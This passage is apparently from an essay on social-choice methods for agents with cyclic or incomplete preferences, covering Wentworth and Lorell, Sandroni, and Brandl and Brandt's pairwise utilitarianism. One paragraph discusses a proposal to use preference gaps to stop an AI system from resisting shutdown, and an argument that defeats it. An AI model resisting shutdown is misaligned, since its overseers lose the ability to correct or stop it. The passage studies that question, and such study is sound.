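| With the agreement | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The agreement moves 20 percentage points of probability from C to B, which both sub-agents prefer to C, and leaves the chance of A unchanged. If the pay sub-agent had always given up its veto, the chance of A would have fallen to 20%, which it might not have accepted.

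The members make the random draw once, when they reach the agreement. With a probability of one quarter, the agent then ranks job B above A and A above C. Otherwise it has no preference between A and B and puts both above C. A utility function can represent its choices in either case, because the missing preference between A and B in the second case works like a tie. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same kind of trade is available whenever the agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third.

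The agent ends up with one utility function, but its ranking B, A, C is a compromise that matches neither the ranking by pay nor the ranking by interest. Each member can also refuse any agreement that would make it worse off, which protects it from a deal that adopts the other's ranking. Wentworth and Lorell don't determine which agreement the members would reach in more complicated cases, so one member might still get most of the gains.

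Arrow's theorem implies that a general policy of making such agreements must break one of his conditions, and here it breaks independence. If interest ranked the jobs B, A, C instead of B, C, A, both members would agree that C is worst, so they would have nothing to trade. The agent would then never rank B above A. Under the original rankings it sometimes does, even though each member compares A and B the same way in both cases.

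The argument also doesn't help the job seeker whose three criteria produce a cycle. No job is better than another on pay, interest and location together, so moving probability from one job to another can't improve the outcome on all three.

Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list several weaknesses. The members look ahead when they make the agreement but not when they vote on exchanges. This could make sense if a designer or evolution set the agent's preferences beforehand. If the members also look ahead when voting, they will value a job partly for what they might later exchange it for. Those values change as time runs out or new information arrives, so the members would need to agree on a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

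The members may also disagree about which offers to expect. If pay thinks the chance of starting with C is 10%, it can be sure of gaining only if it gives up its veto with a probability of at most one ninth. If interest thinks the chance is 30%, it can be sure of gaining only if pay gives up its veto with a probability of at least three sevenths. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance between the members might solve this.

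A further objection is that the agreement improves only the overall odds. A job seeker who starts with C ends up with A, and one who starts with A sometimes ends up with B. The committee doesn't regard either exchange as an improvement. An agent that cares only about the odds has a reason to accept the agreement, but one that judges each exchange from its starting point does not. Someone devoted to their present job might reasonably refuse to give it up for the sake of a better outcome in a different version of events.

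The agent may also get some of the gain without completing its preferences. If a job seeker with C knows that A will be available first and then B, both members can approve the whole plan to move from C to A to B. The member for pay has to promise not to veto the second step, but that promise covers only this plan and leaves the agent's other preference gaps open. This matters for Elliott Thornley's proposal to use gaps in an AI system's preferences to keep it from resisting shutdown. Wentworth and Lorell think their argument defeats the proposal unless someone finds a way around it.

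### Letting another sub-agent decide

The agent could also let different sub-agents make different choices. In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), Gibbard traces Arrow's result mainly to combining independence with fixity, his term for the requirement that choices follow a preference that doesn't depend on which options are available. In *The Consistency of Social and Individual Choices* (2014), Sandroni relaxes this requirement.

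Someone who always follows one ranking, and picks A from a set of options, will also pick A from any subset that contains it. Economists call this condition the weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP. Sandroni replaces it with Weak WARP. If someone picks A when only A and B are available, and also picks A from a larger set that includes both, they must not pick B from any subset of the larger set that contains both. The person who never takes the largest slice of cake violates WARP but satisfies Weak WARP.

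Sandroni's rule for two sub-agents normally lets the first one choose. The second chooses instead if the first's choice conflicts with a choice the first would make from fewer options, and the second's choice doesn't. For example, suppose the first compares jobs two at a time and prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, but picks B from all three because B looks like a safe compromise. If the second would pick A from the three, the second decides, and the agent's choices fit the ranking A, B, C.

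Sandroni proves that if both sub-agents satisfy Weak WARP, the agent does too. The rule also satisfies independence, and neither sub-agent always decides. But the first sub-agent makes every choice between two options. If it follows a consistent ranking, its choices never conflict, so it makes all the other choices too. The second sub-agent decides only when the first is inconsistent, so the rule doesn't help a job seeker whose criteria are rankings.

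Weak WARP doesn't exclude cycles either. With three jobs, no set lies between a pair and the full list, so the condition allows any pattern of choices, including cyclic ones.

Sandroni also proves that, with two sub-agents and at least four options, no delegation rule that satisfies independence and preserves Weak WARP can give each sub-agent at least one choice that it always decides. The proof begins by showing that one sub-agent must decide every choice between two options.

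### Dividing time or probability

An agent can also keep its cycle and choose a mixture of the options. A job seeker might spend four months of the year in each job, or pick one at random. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) shows that an agent that can mix its options can satisfy unanimity and independence without a dictator, if it gives up transitivity.

They assume that preferences over mixtures are continuous and convex. Continuity means that a small enough change in a mixture doesn't overturn a strict preference. Convexity means, among other things, that if two mixtures are both better than a third, any blend of the two is also better than the third. They also assume a kind of symmetry, which allows preferences to be represented by a number for each pair of mixtures. The number is positive if the first mixture is better and negative if the second is,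 and swapping the two only changes its sign. The number for two mixtures is the average of the numbers for all the pairs of options they might produce.

These assumptions still allow many different preferences, and Brandl and Brandt's first theorem narrows them down. It applies when there are at least four options and the rule satisfies unanimity and independence and treats all individuals alike. Individuals may rank the options themselves in any way. The range of allowed preferences must include complete indifference and the reverse of every preference it contains, and it must not favour particular options. It must also allow a further option to rank below any four others.

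Under these conditions, each individual must prefer whichever of two mixtures is more likely to give the better option when one option is drawn at random from each. Suppose one individual ranks jobs by pay, with A best, then B, then C. That individual must be indifferent between B and an equal mixture of A and C, and must prefer a mixture of two thirds A and one third C to B. This holds even if B pays almost as much as A and far more than C.

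By the second theorem, when there are at least five options, a rule for combining such preferences satisfies independence and the stronger form of unanimity exactly when it adds up the individuals' numbers, each multiplied by a positive weight. If the rule also treats everyone alike, the weights are equal. The combined number for A against B is then the majority margin, which is how many criteria favour A minus how many favour B. Brandl and Brandt call this rule *pairwise utilitarianism*. It also works with three jobs, but other rules then meet the conditions too.

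### Finding the best mixture

A cycle leaves no single best job, but there is always a random mixture of jobs that nothing beats on average. This follows from a game in which two players each name a job, and the player whose job wins the majority vote takes points from the other equal to the margin of votes. By the minimax theorem, each player can pick jobs with probabilities that at least break even on average, whatever the opponent does, and those probabilities give the unbeaten mixture.

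In the original job cycle, where the three margins are equal, the game is the same as rock, paper, scissors. If a player names each job a third of the time and the opponent always names A, the player wins with C, loses with B and ties with A, for an average of zero. The same holds if the opponent always names B or always names C. Any other mixture loses on average to at least one of the jobs, so the best mixture is to name each job a third of the time. No criterion dominates, because each criterion's top-ranked job is chosen a third of the time.

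When the margins differ, each job's share in a three-job cycle is proportional to the margin between the other two.

| Example | A over B | B over C | C over A | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three criteria | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Nine criteria | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3/9 | 1/9 | 5/9 |
| Brandl and Brandt's 100 delegates | 40 | 10 | 10 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

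The second row is the earlier example in which reversing the weakest link put C last. The best mixture instead gives C the largest share. C loses only to B, which gets a small share because A beats it so heavily.

The delegates in the third row choose between budget proposals. A fourth proposal, D, loses heavily to A and C and gets no share. The mixture spends 25% of the budget on education, 26.7% on transport, 30% on health and 18.3% on the military. Withdrawing D would not change the mixture.

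If one option beats every other, it gets the whole share, so the shares can change abruptly when a single criterion changes its ranking. In the nine-criteria example, suppose one of the criteria that ranked the jobs C, A, B switches to A, C, B. A now beats C by 5 to 4 and still beats B, so A's share rises from a third to the whole, and C's falls from five ninths to zero.

With unequal weights, a criterion can dominate comparisons between options but not comparisons that involve mixtures. If pay has a weight of 3 and interest and location each have a weight of 1, pay decides every comparison between two jobs unless it ranks them equally. But pay only slightly prefers a mixture of 51% A and 49% C to B, because the mixture wins 51% of the imaginary draws and loses 49%. That difference of 0.02 becomes 0.06 after weighting. Interest ranks B above both A and C, which counts a full point against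 the mixture, so B wins if location is close to indifferent.

### What mixing costs

Many choices don't allow mixtures of the required kind. Few employers would hire someone for a third of the working week, and four months in each of three jobs may be worth less than the average of a full year in each. Brandl and Brandt note that their assumptions leave out diminishing returns and any benefit from combining particular options. A lottery avoids these problems, but it leaves the job seeker with one job, and in the original cycle another job always beats it on most criteria. The job seeker would therefore have to commit to the result of the draw.

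Mixing doesn't remove the cycle among the jobs, and the agent still follows it when choosing between two jobs. Brandl and Brandt reply to the money pump that an agent offered all the mixtures at once would pick its favourite and have no reason to exchange it. But the dean offers contracts one at a time. In the original cycle, the agent is also indifferent between the equal mixture and any single job, so if it is willing to make exchanges when indifferent, it could give up the mixture for A and then start paying for swaps.

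The method can create cycles even with a single criterion, which may be a drawback for an agent trying to repair its cyclic preferences. Suppose jobs A, B, C and D are ranked from highest to lowest paid, and the agent can choose C for certain, a gamble with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of D, or a gamble with a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of D. C beats the gamble on A 60% of the time. The gamble on A beats the gamble on B 40% of the time, loses 36% of the time, and otherwise ties. The gamble on B beats C 60% of the time. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna that found evidence of such preferences in people.

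An agent whose criteria measure how much better one job is than another has to discard that information. If the criteria instead evaluate lotteries by expected utility, the agent can satisfy the conditions and treat the criteria alike only by letting each criterion sort the options into at most two levels, acceptable and unacceptable. The resulting rule is approval voting, which ranks options by the number of criteria on which they are acceptable.

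Independence must also be limited to sets that consist of all the mixtures of some given jobs, such as every way of dividing time between A and B. If it applied to every convex set of mixtures, no rule would satisfy Brandl and Brandt's conditions.

Finally, the combined preference usually can't serve as an input to the same rule. Suppose A beats B and C on pay, with B and C tied, while A and B tie on interest and both beat C. Adding the numbers for the two criteria gives A a margin of 1 over B and 2 over C, but under the first theorem an individual can't prefer A to C twice as strongly as A to B. A sub-agent with several criteria of its own would therefore have to discard the strengths of its preferences before a larger agent could combine them with those of other sub-agents.
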